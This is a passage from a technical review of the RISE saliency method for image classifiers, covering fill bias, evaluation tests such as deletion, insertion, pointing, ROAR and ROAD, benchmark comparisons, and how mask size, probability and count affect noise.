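where the matrix $W$ and the list $b$ are fitted on pairs of masked and complete inputs. The fitting makes the corrected answer for each masked input match the network's original answer for the complete one as closely as possible. The problem is convex, meaning that it has no false optima in which the fitting could get stuck, and each run took five seconds or less. Because the bias grows with the amount of masking, they recommend a separate correction for each level.

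MCal consistently reduced missingness bias on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, often by more than retraining or changing the architecture did. Much of this advantage seems to come from correcting each level separately, since a single correction for all levels usually did worse than retraining. Accuracy did not fall. On the brain scans, the patches that LIME and SHAP selected from the corrected model better preserved its confidence when the rest of the scan was blanked out, and LIME tended to give less importance to the borders of the scan, where tumours are unlikely. However, because the confidence test also blanks out patches, it has the same problem.

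MCal suits RISE better than the other remedies in one respect, because all it needs from the network is its scores. It also requires a collection of suitable images and a manageable number of classes. For the thousand classes of ImageNet, $W$ and $b$ contain 1,001,000 numbers, which could easily overfit a small collection. Sridhar and colleagues suggest restricting $W$ to its diagonal in such cases.

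MCal's correction also cannot restore a distinction that the network lost when it processed the fill, because two masked pictures with identical raw scores receive identical corrected scores. The resulting heatmap explains the network and its correction together. For someone auditing the network alone, this is a milder version of the problem with retraining.

### Is the question legitimate anyway?

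A defender of RISE could reply that nothing needs correcting, because RISE averages scores that the network actually returns. The question "What does the model do with this region hidden?" is valid and has a true answer. It is the right question for a camera whose lens may get dirty, provided the fill resembles dirt. Chang and colleagues call it "a somewhat unusual question", but they are criticizing its usefulness rather than its validity.

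Some of the fill's influence also cancels out, because RISE's ranking depends only on the difference between a region's visible and hidden averages, and both come from pictures that are about half fill. If every grey cell lowers the "sheep" score by 0.01, wherever it is, then uncovering any cell raises the score by an extra 0.01 and the ranking stays the same. This may help explain why RISE can produce sensible maps from pictures that look strange to the network. The cancellation fails if grey lowers the score more in some places than in others, or if the blotches together resemble something else, such as a maze. It also helps little if the fill pushes nearly all the scores to zero, because the remaining differences may be too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

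The defence works only for a narrow reading of the map. Most people who look at a heatmap want to know which parts of the complete photograph the network used. In the freight car example, the score collapsed when grey covered the background, but a plausible replacement did less damage, so the collapse does not show that the network had recognised the car by its background. Likewise, a doctor who learned that the tumour classifier "relied on" the edge of a scan would have learned only how the classifier responds to black patches there.

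A user with only query access can check whether the fill is making a region stand out by making the map again with a different fill, which doubles the number of queries. If the region stands out with only one of black, grey and blur, the user has good reason to suspect the fill. No single colour is likely to be responsible if it stands out with all three.

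## How are heatmaps tested, and how does RISE score?

A heatmap that looks the same with three different fills can still be wrong. Researchers can't check it against the network's true reasons, because those are what the map is supposed to reveal, so they test it indirectly. Some tests measure whether the map predicts how removing pixels changes the class score. Others check whether it points to the object a person would pick out.

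Petsiuk and colleagues argue for testing heatmaps against the model rather than against hand-drawn boxes. In their example of a car photographed on a road, the classifier may recognise the car partly by the road. A correct heatmap would then mark the road, but a test against a box drawn around the car would count this as an error. An automatic test also saves people the work of drawing boxes. The argument is sound, although a box is still a useful rough check when there is good reason to think that the classifier relies on the object.

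### Deletion, insertion and the pointing game

The deletion score measures how fast the class probability falls as the most important pixels disappear:

1. Run the network on the complete picture and record the class probability, $h_0$.
2. Set the highest-scoring pixels on the heatmap to zero, run the network again and record $h_1$.
3. Continue down the ranking until the picture is blank.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

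If the removal takes $n$ equal steps and straight lines join the readings, the area is

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{h_{i-1} + h_i}{2}$$

A lower deletion score is better. Suppose the probabilities over four steps are 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 for one map, and 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0 for another. Their deletion scores are 0.21 and 0.59, so the first map is better at finding the pixels that keep the probability high. Sakowicz removed 224 pixels at a time, so a 224-by-224 picture takes 224 steps and 225 queries.

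The insertion score reverses the process, starting from a heavily blurred copy of the picture and restoring the original pixels in order of importance. The score is again the area under the curve, but higher is better, because the probability should rise quickly if the map is good.

Petsiuk and colleagues use a blurred background for insertion and a constant fill for deletion. If insertion started from a plain background, the restored region would have a sharp outline, and a classifier might classify an oval region as a balloon. Blurring the background avoids most sharp edges. For deletion, blur removes too little, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings and the coarse shapes that remain. Petsiuk and colleagues say a constant fill suits the aim of fooling the classifier as quickly as possible. This is an odd aim for a test of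 explanations, since a fill can also fool a classifier by adding misleading evidence.

The pointing game uses only the heatmap's highest point. If it falls inside a box that a person drew around an object of the right class, the map scores a hit, and otherwise a miss. The accuracy is

$$\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

averaged over the classes. The rest of the map has no effect on the result.

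### The 2018 results and a later rerun

Petsiuk and colleagues computed deletion and insertion scores for two classifiers on the ImageNet validation images. The last row of the table shows Sakowicz's 2022 attempt to reproduce the RISE results.

| Method | Queries per map | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1, plus a partial backward pass | 0.1232 | 0.6766 | 0.1087 | 0.6149 |
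| Sliding window | 441 | 0.1421 | 0.6618 | 0.1158 | 0.5917 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.1217 | 0.6940 | 0.1014 | 0.6167 |
| RISE | 8,000 (4,000 for VGG16) | 0.1076 | 0.7267 | 0.0980 | 0.6663 |
| RISE, Sakowicz's rerun | 8,000 (4,000 for VGG16) | 0.0988 | 0.6582 | 0.0880 | 0.5971 |

In the original results, RISE had the best score in every column, ahead of even the white-box Grad-CAM. Its lead was clearest on insertion. On VGG16, its deletion score beat LIME's by only 0.0034, not much more than the standard deviation of 0.0025 across RISE runs.

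LIME used 1,000 samples, the default in its published code, while RISE used four or eight times as many. The sliding window was 64 pixels wide and moved 8 pixels at a time, giving 441 positions (21 in each direction). Sakowicz also found that, on 142 photographs that each showed one object, raising the number of masks from 1,000 to 4,000 improved RISE's average insertion score from 0.661 to 0.670 and its deletion score from 0.098 to 0.091. These gains are smaller than RISE's 2018 leads over LIME on ResNet50 (0.033 and 0.014), so RISE would probably still have led with 1,000 masks. LIME might also have improved with more samples, but Petsiuk and colleagues did not test this.

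Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE's pointing-game accuracy with published results for white-box methods on two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and MSCOCO. On VGG16, RISE was the most accurate, with 87.3% on VOC and 50.7% on MSCOCO, compared with 80.0% and 49.6% for the next best method. On ResNet50, RISE scored 88.9% and 55.6%, behind CAM's 90.6% and 58.4%. CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, works only on networks with a particular arrangement of final layers, and the comparison has no CAM result for VGG16.

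Sakowicz reran RISE on all 50,000 validation pictures with the original settings. The deletion scores were better than the published ones and the insertion scores were worse. Sakowicz ruled out the analysis code, the test procedure and lower-precision arithmetic, but never found the cause of the differences.

The rerun's insertion score of 0.6582 for ResNet50 is lower than the published scores of all three rivals. But Sakowicz copied those scores from the 2018 paper without rerunning the methods, so whatever lowered RISE's score might have lowered theirs too. All four of the rerun's scores are 8% to 10% below the originals, including the deletion scores, for which lower is better. Worse heatmaps would normally have raised the deletion scores. Lower class probabilities throughout could explain the pattern, perhaps because the two tests followed different classes or used different copies of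 the networks. RISE's 2018 lead on insertion remains unconfirmed until someone runs all four methods with the same code.

These scores also depend on the network and the pictures, so comparing them across studies makes little sense. Insertion scores were better on ResNet50, but every method's deletion score was better on VGG16, although Petsiuk and colleagues say that the results were better for ResNet50 because it is the better classifier. A network that gives lower probabilities overall will tend to have lower scores on both tests, whatever the quality of the heatmaps.

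RISE also scores worse on pictures with more objects. In Sakowicz's rerun on ResNet50, its deletion score rose from 0.096 for pictures with one object to 0.132 for those with five or more, because the remaining objects keep the probability high while the first ones disappear. Pointing accuracy fell from 88.7% to 75.9%, probably because the objects in crowded pictures are smaller and their boxes cover slightly less of the picture in total.

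### Convolutional networks and transformers

*Does Explainability Transfer?*, published in August 2026, makes a much broader comparison, of 13 explanation methods on eight networks: the convolutional ResNet-50, the original vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and six later designs that change how attention works or combine it with convolution. It tested every method on the same 1,000 photographs. It did not compute deletion or insertion scores, but it included the pointing game.

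| Network | RISE | LIME | Sliding window | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Swin-B | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

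On ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.82 and tied for last place among the eleven methods that could run on that network. It tied with the plain gradient, one of the oldest and simplest white-box methods. A randomly chosen point would score about 0.61 in this test because the objects' boxes cover more than half of the average picture. RISE's 0.68 on two of the transformers is therefore barely better than guessing.

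RISE did much better than Grad-CAM on the two EfficientViT networks. Their form of attention spreads information across the whole picture, so Grad-CAM, which reads an internal layer, put its peak in the wrong place. RISE does not use internal layers. A method's rank on one network only weakly predicted its rank on another, with an average rank correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

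Using too few masks could explain some of RISE's low score on the benchmark, which does not report how many were used. With too few masks, sampling noise can move the heatmap's highest point off the object. On Sakowicz's single-object photographs, RISE's pointing accuracy was 76% with 100 masks and 87% with 4,000.

The pointing game also makes some methods look better than they are. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on three networks, but only 0.51 to 0.60 when the researchers measured how much of the heatmap's total value fell within the object's exact outline. They did not compute this stricter measure for RISE or the other perturbation methods.

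RISE ranked best overall on robustness, which the benchmark measures as the largest relative change in a heatmap when the picture changes slightly. Its values ranged from 0.19 to 0.44, while some white-box methods were stable on most networks but much less stable on one. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.2 on ViT-B/16. RISE's advantage was statistically significant only over LIME and the gradient method GradientSHAP.

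RISE's maps were also by far the most diffuse, with concentration scores of 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.76 to 0.90 for LIME. The constant that RISE adds to every pixel could contribute to both results, because it makes a map look flatter and any change look proportionally smaller. The researchers say they rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1, which should remove most of the constant, but it is hard to see how a smooth map rescaled this way could be so flat.

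Two further tests were meant to measure faithfulness, or how well an explanation reflects what the model used. Faithfulness correlation changes random sets of 224 pixels and checks whether sets with higher heatmap values affect the output more. The methods did not differ significantly ($p = 0.57$), and all the average scores were close to zero. Since 224 pixels are less than half a percent of the picture, changing them may have too little effect to measure.

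The second test, the faithfulness estimate, removes 448 pixels at a time. RISE had the highest score on three of the eight networks and the third highest on ResNet-50, but the differences between methods were not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests ($p = 0.055$). The benchmark paper concludes that compute-intensive perturbation methods bring little practical gain. That conclusion is reasonable for finding objects, but the evidence on faithfulness is too weak to support or refute it.

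### An industrial audit

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, from May 2026, tested whether a heatmap's faithfulness depends on how well the explanation method suits the network's design. The researchers paired each of four networks with a white-box method that suited it. They used Grad-CAM for three networks and, for ViT-Tiny, attention rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights across its layers. They then applied RISE to all four as a control.

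The main dataset consisted of wafer maps, small grids showing which chips on a silicon wafer are faulty. The networks had to name the pattern of faults. A second, exploratory dataset contained photographs of manufactured goods, such as carpets and transistors, which the networks classified as good or defective. Each table cell gives the deletion score, then the insertion score. Unlike Petsiuk and colleagues, the researchers started insertion from an all-zero image.

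| Network | Wafers, white-box | Wafers, RISE | Photographs, white-box | Photographs, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 + CBAM | 0.486 / 0.531 | 0.091 / 0.858 | 0.413 / 0.846 | 0.886 / 0.905 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 / 0.501 | 0.130 / 0.823 | 0.671 / 0.944 | 0.938 / 0.937 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.432 / 0.480 | 0.096 / 0.823 | 0.509 / 0.909 | 0.709 / 0.927 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 / 0.689 | 0.093 / 0.818 | 0.770 / 0.855 | 0.656 / 0.792 |

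On the wafers, RISE beat the white-box methods by a wide margin in every comparison. Its deletion scores were all between 0.091 and 0.130, while theirs ranged from 0.221 to 0.544 (lower is better). The large gaps between the white-box scores therefore came mainly from the explanation methods, not the networks. For the two convolutional networks, Grad-CAM's deletion scores were about the same as the scores from removing pixels in random order (roughly 0.5). Without a control such as RISE, an engineer might have concluded that no heatmap could explain these networks.

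RISE did far worse on the photographs. Grad-CAM had the better deletion score on all three networks where the researchers used it. Replacing the 8 × 8 mask grid with finer 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 grids did not consistently help RISE, but the researchers tested these on only 50 pictures and did not vary the number of masks. The researchers suggest that earlier training on ImageNet may have given the networks very different internal features.

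The scores suggest another explanation, which is that a blank patch may well look like a defect to the network. All the test photographs showed defective goods, and for DenseNet121, RISE scored 0.938 on deletion and 0.937 on insertion, so the network stayed about 94% confident on average whether pixels were being removed or restored. If blank patches do look like defects, almost every masked picture would get a high score, and RISE would have little but sampling noise to work from. But on a wafer map, zero is the background value, so blanking looks much more natural to the network.

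For three of the four networks, which method scored better also depended on whether deletion or insertion was used. On the photographs, Grad-CAM scored better on deletion for ResNet18 and Swin-Tiny, while RISE scored better on insertion. For ViT-Tiny, RISE scored better on deletion and attention rollout scored better on insertion.

The rankings also depended on what replaced the deleted pixels. When the researchers repeated the deletion test on the wafers with a blur instead of zeros, ViT-Tiny's attention rollout fell from first to third among the white-box pairings, as its score went from 0.221 to 0.693. Grad-CAM on ResNet18 moved from third to first. The researchers note that blurring a small cluster of faults can leave enough of it visible for the network to recognise. They did not repeat this test for RISE, so its excellent scores on the wafers all come from tests that set pixels to zero,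 as RISE's own masks do.

### A test that resembles the method

The deletion test and RISE both hide parts of a picture and record the network's score, RISE at random and the deletion test in a chosen order. RISE therefore builds its map from the network's responses to blanking, whereas Grad-CAM uses only activations and gradients from the complete picture. If blank patches themselves raise or lower the network's score for a class, the RISE map will include this effect and may do better on the deletion test because of it.

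The test is still useful despite this resemblance, because RISE measures average effects over random masks, and the test checks whether those averages predict what happens under one particular sequence of masks, most of which look nothing like those RISE used. RISE can fail such a test badly, as it did on the photographs of manufactured goods. The resemblance also can't explain why RISE beat LIME and the sliding window in 2018, since both hide parts of the picture too. It does weaken the comparison with Grad-CAM, which doesn't hide parts of the picture, and a good deletion score is only weak evidence of how the network treats the complete picture.

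The insertion test in the 2018 paper is less circular because it uses a blur, which RISE's masks do not. Insertion was therefore the stronger evidence for RISE, which makes the unexplained gap in Sakowicz's insertion scores more unfortunate.

Both tests also feed the network out-of-distribution pictures. A random ranking would have scored better than a sensible one, judging by the accuracy curves from Balasubramanian and Feizi's experiment with black squares.

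### Retraining the network

Hooker and colleagues proposed a way around this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), trains a new network on the damaged pictures so that blank patches are no longer unfamiliar:

1. Make a heatmap for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each picture, such as 30%, with a constant.
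3. Train a new network on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures, and repeat for other shares.

If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels contained information that the new network could not find elsewhere, which counts in the heatmap's favour.

This test requires training many networks. Hooker and colleagues trained five for each combination of method and share. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels, with three training runs each. Those 120 runs would have been too many on ImageNet, so the researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures. With RISE, making the heatmaps also takes a lot of computation. ImageNet has nearly 1.3 million training pictures, which at 8,000 masks each would take about ten billion queries.

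ROAR tests what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, not what the original network used. If the pictures contain two equally good clues and the original network used only one, a faithful heatmap will mark that one. Once those pixels are removed, the new network can learn to use the other clue, and its accuracy will hardly fall.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give a small example in which a map with no information about the network gets the better score. Each picture has two pixels, and only the first determines the correct label. If the heatmap marks the second pixel as important, ROAR removes it, and the new network learns the label perfectly from the first. The heatmap then gets the worst possible score, even if the original network relied on the second pixel. A rule that always marks the first pixel, whatever the network, gets a perfect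 score.

### Removing pixels less visibly

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, identified another problem with pixel removal. The shape of the removed area can reveal the answer. A retrained network can learn to recognise an object-shaped hole, so a map that traces the object accurately may get a poor score.

Their alternative, ROAD (Remove and Debias), fills each removed pixel by interpolating from its neighbours and adding a little noise. This makes the hole harder to see, so they skip the retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation. *H-Sets* (2026), which introduces a new explanation method, used ROAD, citing the artefacts that deletion and insertion create and the computation ROAR requires. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that the interpolation relies on the properties of images,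 so ROAD does not work for other kinds of data.

RISE has done fairly well on ROAD, whose fill doesn't match RISE's masks. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) compared nine methods on satellite images of land burnt by wildfires. RISE came third both for removing the most important parts first (0.129, where lower is better) and for removing the least important first (0.624, where higher is better). The paper's own method came first, with 0.114 and 0.657. RISE's lead over fourth-placed integrated gradients was only 0.002 and 0.001, well within the reported variability. KernelSHAP was clearly behind, at 0.170 and 0.588. This is one dataset, but it suggests that RISE's good deletion scores don't come only from matching fills.

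ROAR and ROAD both tend to give better scores to blurry heatmaps. Song and colleagues smoothed heatmaps from several white-box methods and simple baselines, without using the picture or the network again. Smoothing cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

This is probably because a smooth map removes pixels in solid blocks, which destroys more of the picture's content than removing scattered pixels. In a test on bird photographs, a retrained network had 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was deleted, but 28% when a random rectangle of the same area was deleted. Song and colleagues did not test RISE, but its smooth masks produce smooth maps, so it probably benefits. A fairer comparison would smooth every method's maps to the same degree before scoring them.

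### Randomising the weights

A check that takes much less work tests only whether the heatmap depends on the network at all. Sakowicz describes the version in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, published by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed its ability to classify, and regenerated the heatmap each time. They also retrained the network on randomly shuffled labels. A heatmap that barely changes in these tests cannot be describing what the network learned.

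Some popular white-box methods failed. Guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the layers, still produced a recognisable outline of the object after the network had become useless. Such a map looks convincing because it reflects the edges in the picture, which is one reason not to judge heatmaps by eye.

RISE should pass because its map depends on the network only through the scores. If random weights make the scores nearly the same for every mask, the map becomes almost flat apart from sampling noise. If they produce different scores, the map changes too. Sakowicz reports that Petsiuk and colleagues confirmed this by experiment in their later work on object detectors.

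However, a RISE map of a randomised network can still resemble the picture. If the random weights happen to make the output rise with overall brightness, the map would highlight a white sheep on dark grass, and it would be correct, because that network does respond to the sheep's brightness. Rescaling the colours could also make a nearly flat map look vivid, so anyone running this check on RISE should compare the values before rescaling.

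A map can pass without being accurate. A RISE map made from ten masks would be mostly noise, but it would still pass because it too depends on the network only through its scores.

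## What errors come from random, coarse masks, and can they be reduced?

A RISE map made from only ten masks is mostly noise, meaning errors that depend on which masks the program happened to draw. Querying the network with more masks reduces this noise, but even a million masks of the same kind would not remove the distortion caused by their size, softness and density.

### Noise from uneven visibility

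Suppose a model returns the same score $c$ for every picture. The correct map is flat, but RISE's published formula does not produce a flat one. It divides each pixel's total by $pN$, the expected number of masks that show the pixel, and the actual number $K(u)$ is usually a little higher or lower:

$$S(u) = \frac{c\,K(u)}{pN}$$

For binary masks, $K(u)$ counts the successes in $N$ independent trials. Its variance is $Np(1-p)$, so the standard deviation of $S(u)$ is

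$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}$$

With $c = 0.5$, $p = 0.5$ and 8,000 masks, the noise is about 0.0056. A region that raises the class score by 0.01 when uncovered stands out in the map by only 0.005, slightly less than the noise. RISE's soft-edged masks lower the noise by about a third, but they also spread each error over a patch of neighbouring pixels, so the noise can look like a faint feature of the picture.

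Dividing by $K(u)$ instead, as the Bubbles ratio does, corrects this error without extra queries and gives every pixel exactly $c$. For soft masks, the divisor is the sum of the pixel's mask values.

A real model's scores also vary from mask to mask, which adds more noise. Let $V_u$ be the average score over masks that show pixel $u$, and $\sigma_u$ the standard deviation of those scores. For binary masks, the published formula has variance

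$$\operatorname{Var}[S(u)] = \frac{\sigma_u^2 + (1-p)\,V_u^2}{pN}$$

Dividing by the actual count removes almost all of the $V_u$ term. With 8,000 masks, $p = 0.5$, $V_u = 0.5$ and $\sigma_u = 0.2$, the standard deviation falls from 0.0064 to 0.0032. Achieving the same reduction by adding masks instead would take about four times as many.

The $\sigma_u$ term remains, and it caused the error in the four-pixel example. Each pixel in that example was visible in exactly two masks, so dividing by the actual count would not have changed the result.

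### How many masks are enough?

Noise changes from one set of masks to the next, so a user can measure it by making the map twice with different masks. In *GeoXplain*, Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026) did this for Aurora, a global weather forecasting model. They used an 18 × 36 grid and replaced the hidden parts of each input field with a smoothed version. The average correlation between maps from two independent sets of masks rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024.

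These two figures are consistent with each other. The variance of the noise should halve each time the number of masks doubles, so a correlation of 0.68 at 1,024 masks implies one of 0.06 at 32. A correlation of 0.95 would require about 9,200 masks by the same rule.

Koprolin and colleagues also replaced the published RISE formula with the slope of a regression of the score on the pixel's visibility:

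$$A(u) = \frac{\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)\,\bigl(M_i(u) - \bar M(u)\bigr)}{\sum_i \bigl(M_i(u) - \bar M(u)\bigr)^2}$$

Here $f_i$ is the score for mask $i$, and the bars denote averages over the masks. For a constant model the slope is zero everywhere, so this formula removes both the noise from uneven visibility and the constant that RISE adds to every pixel. It seems the better default for new software because it uses the same queries as RISE.

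Two maps can look alike but have their highest points in different places, so visual similarity is a poor guide to whether a map has converged. Sakowicz compared maps from separate runs on single-object photographs using structural similarity, a measure on which identical pictures score 1. Runs of only 100 masks scored 0.957, but their pointing accuracy was 11 percentage points lower than with 4,000 masks.

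Running the network with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers also helps, because it can nearly halve the time per map. In Sakowicz's test, 98% of the deletion and insertion scores changed by less than about 2.5%.

### Features cut in two

A cell border can run through the middle of a feature, so that many masks show only half of it. Sakowicz calls this "feature slicing" and demonstrates it on a photograph of several goldfish. With hand-drawn cells that each contained one whole fish, the fish that the network recognised more confidently scored higher on the map. When an extra border cut through the top-scoring fish, a different fish scored highest. When a border cut through that fish too, the maximum moved back to a part of the first one.

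More masks with the same borders would only produce the same wrong ranking. RISE reduces the problem by randomly shifting the borders from mask to mask, but this doesn't help with a feature larger than a cell, because every position of the grid cuts it. If a feature fills four cells, all four are visible in one mask out of 16 at $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.25$, they are all visible in one out of 256, or about 31 of 8,000. If the network needs the whole feature, very few masks will show that it matters.

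### Credit for irrelevant regions

When a mask shows both a relevant region and an irrelevant one, RISE credits both with the score. Sakowicz calls this error "saliency misattribution" and writes that it diminishes as the number of masks grows, but only part of it does.

The error that shrinks comes from chance pairings, such as the one that separated $d$ from $b$ and $c$ in the four-pixel example.

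Using more masks does not shrink the constant in every RISE score. This constant equals the average score of the masked pictures, which usually rises with $p$. The same model returns 0.9 when $a$ is visible and 0.1 when it is hidden. With unlimited masks at $p = 0.125$, $a$ scores 0.9 and the irrelevant pixels score 0.2. At $p = 0.9$, $a$ still scores 0.9 but the irrelevant pixels score 0.82, so every pixel looks important.

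Sakowicz finds the same effect in a photograph of a dog and a cat, where the gap between the dog's cell and an empty one shrank as $p$ rose to 0.9. The thesis explains this as misattribution, but most of it probably comes from the constant, which more sampling does not remove. A user can restore the gap by subtracting the constant and dividing by $1-p$, but the division also magnifies the noise.

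Coarse masks also smear importance onto neighbouring pixels. Only smaller cells narrow this smear, and neither more masks nor subtraction removes it. Suppose the score rises in proportion to the visibility of one important pixel. With RISE's standard masks, an irrelevant pixel one cell width (about 37 pixels) to its side then gets about a quarter of the important pixel's rise above the neutral value.

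### A face that counts against the dog

In one of Sakowicz's maps for "bull mastiff", made with a high $p$, the dog's eyes and snout had the lowest importance. The network also associated that area with other short-faced breeds, such as pug and Shih-Tzu. Under softmax, a feature that supports one class can lower that class's probability if it supports a rival class even more.

A numerical example shows how this depends on $p$. Suppose the classes other than mastiff and pug contribute 100 to the sum in the softmax formula. With only the body visible, the mastiff contributes 1,000 and the pug 10, so the mastiff's probability is 0.90. Uncovering the face triples the mastiff's contribution but multiplies the pug's by 100, so the mastiff's probability falls to 0.73 even though its raw score has risen.

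With the body hidden, both breeds start at 1, and uncovering the face raises the mastiff's probability from 0.010 to 0.015. On average, uncovering the face therefore lowers that probability by about 0.15 at $p = 0.875$, when the body is usually visible, but by only 0.02 at $p = 0.125$. This fits Sakowicz's observation that maps made with a low $p$ did not exclude the face.

Sakowicz left the direct test, removing the softmax layer, for future work. Someone with only query access can do something close to it if the model returns all its probabilities:

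$$\ln p_c - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k} \ln p_k = z_c - \bar z$$

Here $z_c$ is the raw score of class $c$, $C$ is the number of classes and $\bar z$ is the average raw score over all classes. With a thousand classes, the scores of a few rival breeds hardly affect that average, so a map of this quantity would show whether the face supported "bull mastiff" all along.

### Dimmed pixels are not hidden

RISE's soft masks dim many pixels without hiding them completely. To test how much a network can still use, Sakowicz dimmed 50 whole photographs in small steps. At 40% brightness, the network ranked the correct class first for 90% of them.

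Although $p$ is 0.5, RISE's standard masks leave about 59% of the pixels with at least 40% of their original brightness, and about three quarters with at least 20%. The formula gives a pixel at 40% brightness only 0.4 of the score, but the network may be using that pixel almost fully. This weakens the contrast between important and unimportant places. The test may overstate the problem, because a uniformly dim photograph is probably easier to recognise than one with dim patches beside bright ones.

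### Choosing the grid, $p$ and the number of masks

Smaller cells narrow the smear but cut more features and need more masks. In the simplest case, each of $D$ cells adds a fixed amount to the score and the program removes the constant. The correlation between two independent maps is then roughly

$$\frac{N}{N + D}$$

The number of masks needed therefore grows in proportion to the number of cells, so a 14 × 14 grid needs four times as many masks as a 7 × 7 grid. For the weather maps, which have 648 cells, the formula gives 0.05 with 32 masks and 0.61 with 1,024, close to the measured values.

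For RISE's usual 49 cells and 8,000 masks it gives 0.99, but published measurements are lower. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) compared RISE maps made from fewer queries with maps made from 10,000, using a 7 × 7 grid and 500 photographs. The average rank correlation was 0.65 after 1,000 queries and only 0.73 after 7,000. One likely reason is uneven visibility, which can add about as much noise as there is signal when masking barely changes the score.

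Precision also depends on $p$, because the standard error of a cell's estimated effect is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N p (1-p)}$, which is smallest at $p = 0.5$. All else equal, $p = 0.2$ would need 1.6 times as many masks for the same precision, and $p = 0.1$ would need 2.8 times as many. But $p$ also affects which features appear whole and how often rival classes compete, so the most precise setting may not give the best map.

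Sakowicz measured the trade-off on 200 photographs with ResNet50 and 4,000 masks per map. These are the results for ordinary RISE:

| Cells | $p$ | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.112 | 0.630 | 77.3% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.126 | 0.628 | 71.3% |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.101 | 0.641 | 83.8% |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.110 | 0.643 | 78.9% |
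| 49 | 0.25 | 0.094 | 0.648 | 88.7% |
| 49 | 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.658 | 85.4% |
| 81 | 0.25 | 0.090 | 0.646 | 90.3% |
| 81 | 0.5 | 0.093 | 0.661 | 85.9% |

RISE's default of 49 cells and $p = 0.5$ was not the best on any measure. Lowering $p$ to 0.25 improved deletion and pointing on every grid, while insertion was usually better at 0.5. The gains from increasing the grid from 49 to 81 cells are small for a sample of 200 photographs. Sakowicz recommends a $p$ between 0.2 and 0.5, and found that grids finer than about 12 × 12 needed more than 10,000 masks to avoid noisy maps.

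A higher $p$ also makes maps converge faster, so convergence speed can be a misleading measure of their quality. At $p = 1$, the first mask already gives the final map, which contains no information about location.

### Better masks

A mask that hides everything or nothing wastes a query. With an $s \times s$ grid, the chance of drawing one is

$$P_U = p^{s^2} + (1-p)^{s^2}$$

For a 3 × 3 grid with $p = 0.1$, the chance of drawing a useless grid is 39%. Sakowicz checks the grids and redraws the useless ones before running the network. On a 16-cell grid with $p = 0.125$, where about 12% of masks were useless, this made the maps converge 2.5% faster on average for the same number of queries. Redrawing would not help with RISE's default settings, where the chance of a useless grid is less than one in a hundred trillion.

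Sakowicz's other change, called VRISE, replaces the square cells with irregular polygons. The program scatters random points over the picture and assigns each pixel to its nearest point, which produces a Voronoi mesh. It uses many different meshes, so the borders vary in shape as well as position. VRISE needed at least 100 meshes to match RISE's random shifts.

On the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, with ResNet50 and 8,000 queries per method, the polygons improved the deletion score from 0.0988 to 0.0917 and the insertion score from 0.6582 to 0.6659. But pointing accuracy fell from 87.3% to 86.0%. The polygons helped more when the cells were large. With 16 cells and $p = 0.5$, pointing accuracy rose from 71.3% to 75.9%.

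The strength of the blur may matter more than the shape of the cells. RISE's blur depends on its cell size, whereas VRISE sets the two separately. In a broad search of settings, weaker blur improved the maps far more than the polygons did, though the search used only two photographs. Sakowicz did not test square cells with adjustable blur, which would be much simpler to adopt if they worked as well.

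### Better use of the scores

Reducing the number of model runs matters most when each run is slow or the image is very large. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* lists the thousands of runs needed per slide as a main practical constraint on RISE-style methods. Two later methods need fewer runs because they replace RISE's average with another statistic.

Fel and colleagues use Sobol indices, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol introduced to identify the inputs that most influence the variance of a mathematical system's output. The total index of region $i$ is

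$$T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(M) - f(M^{(i)}))^2\bigr]}{2\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

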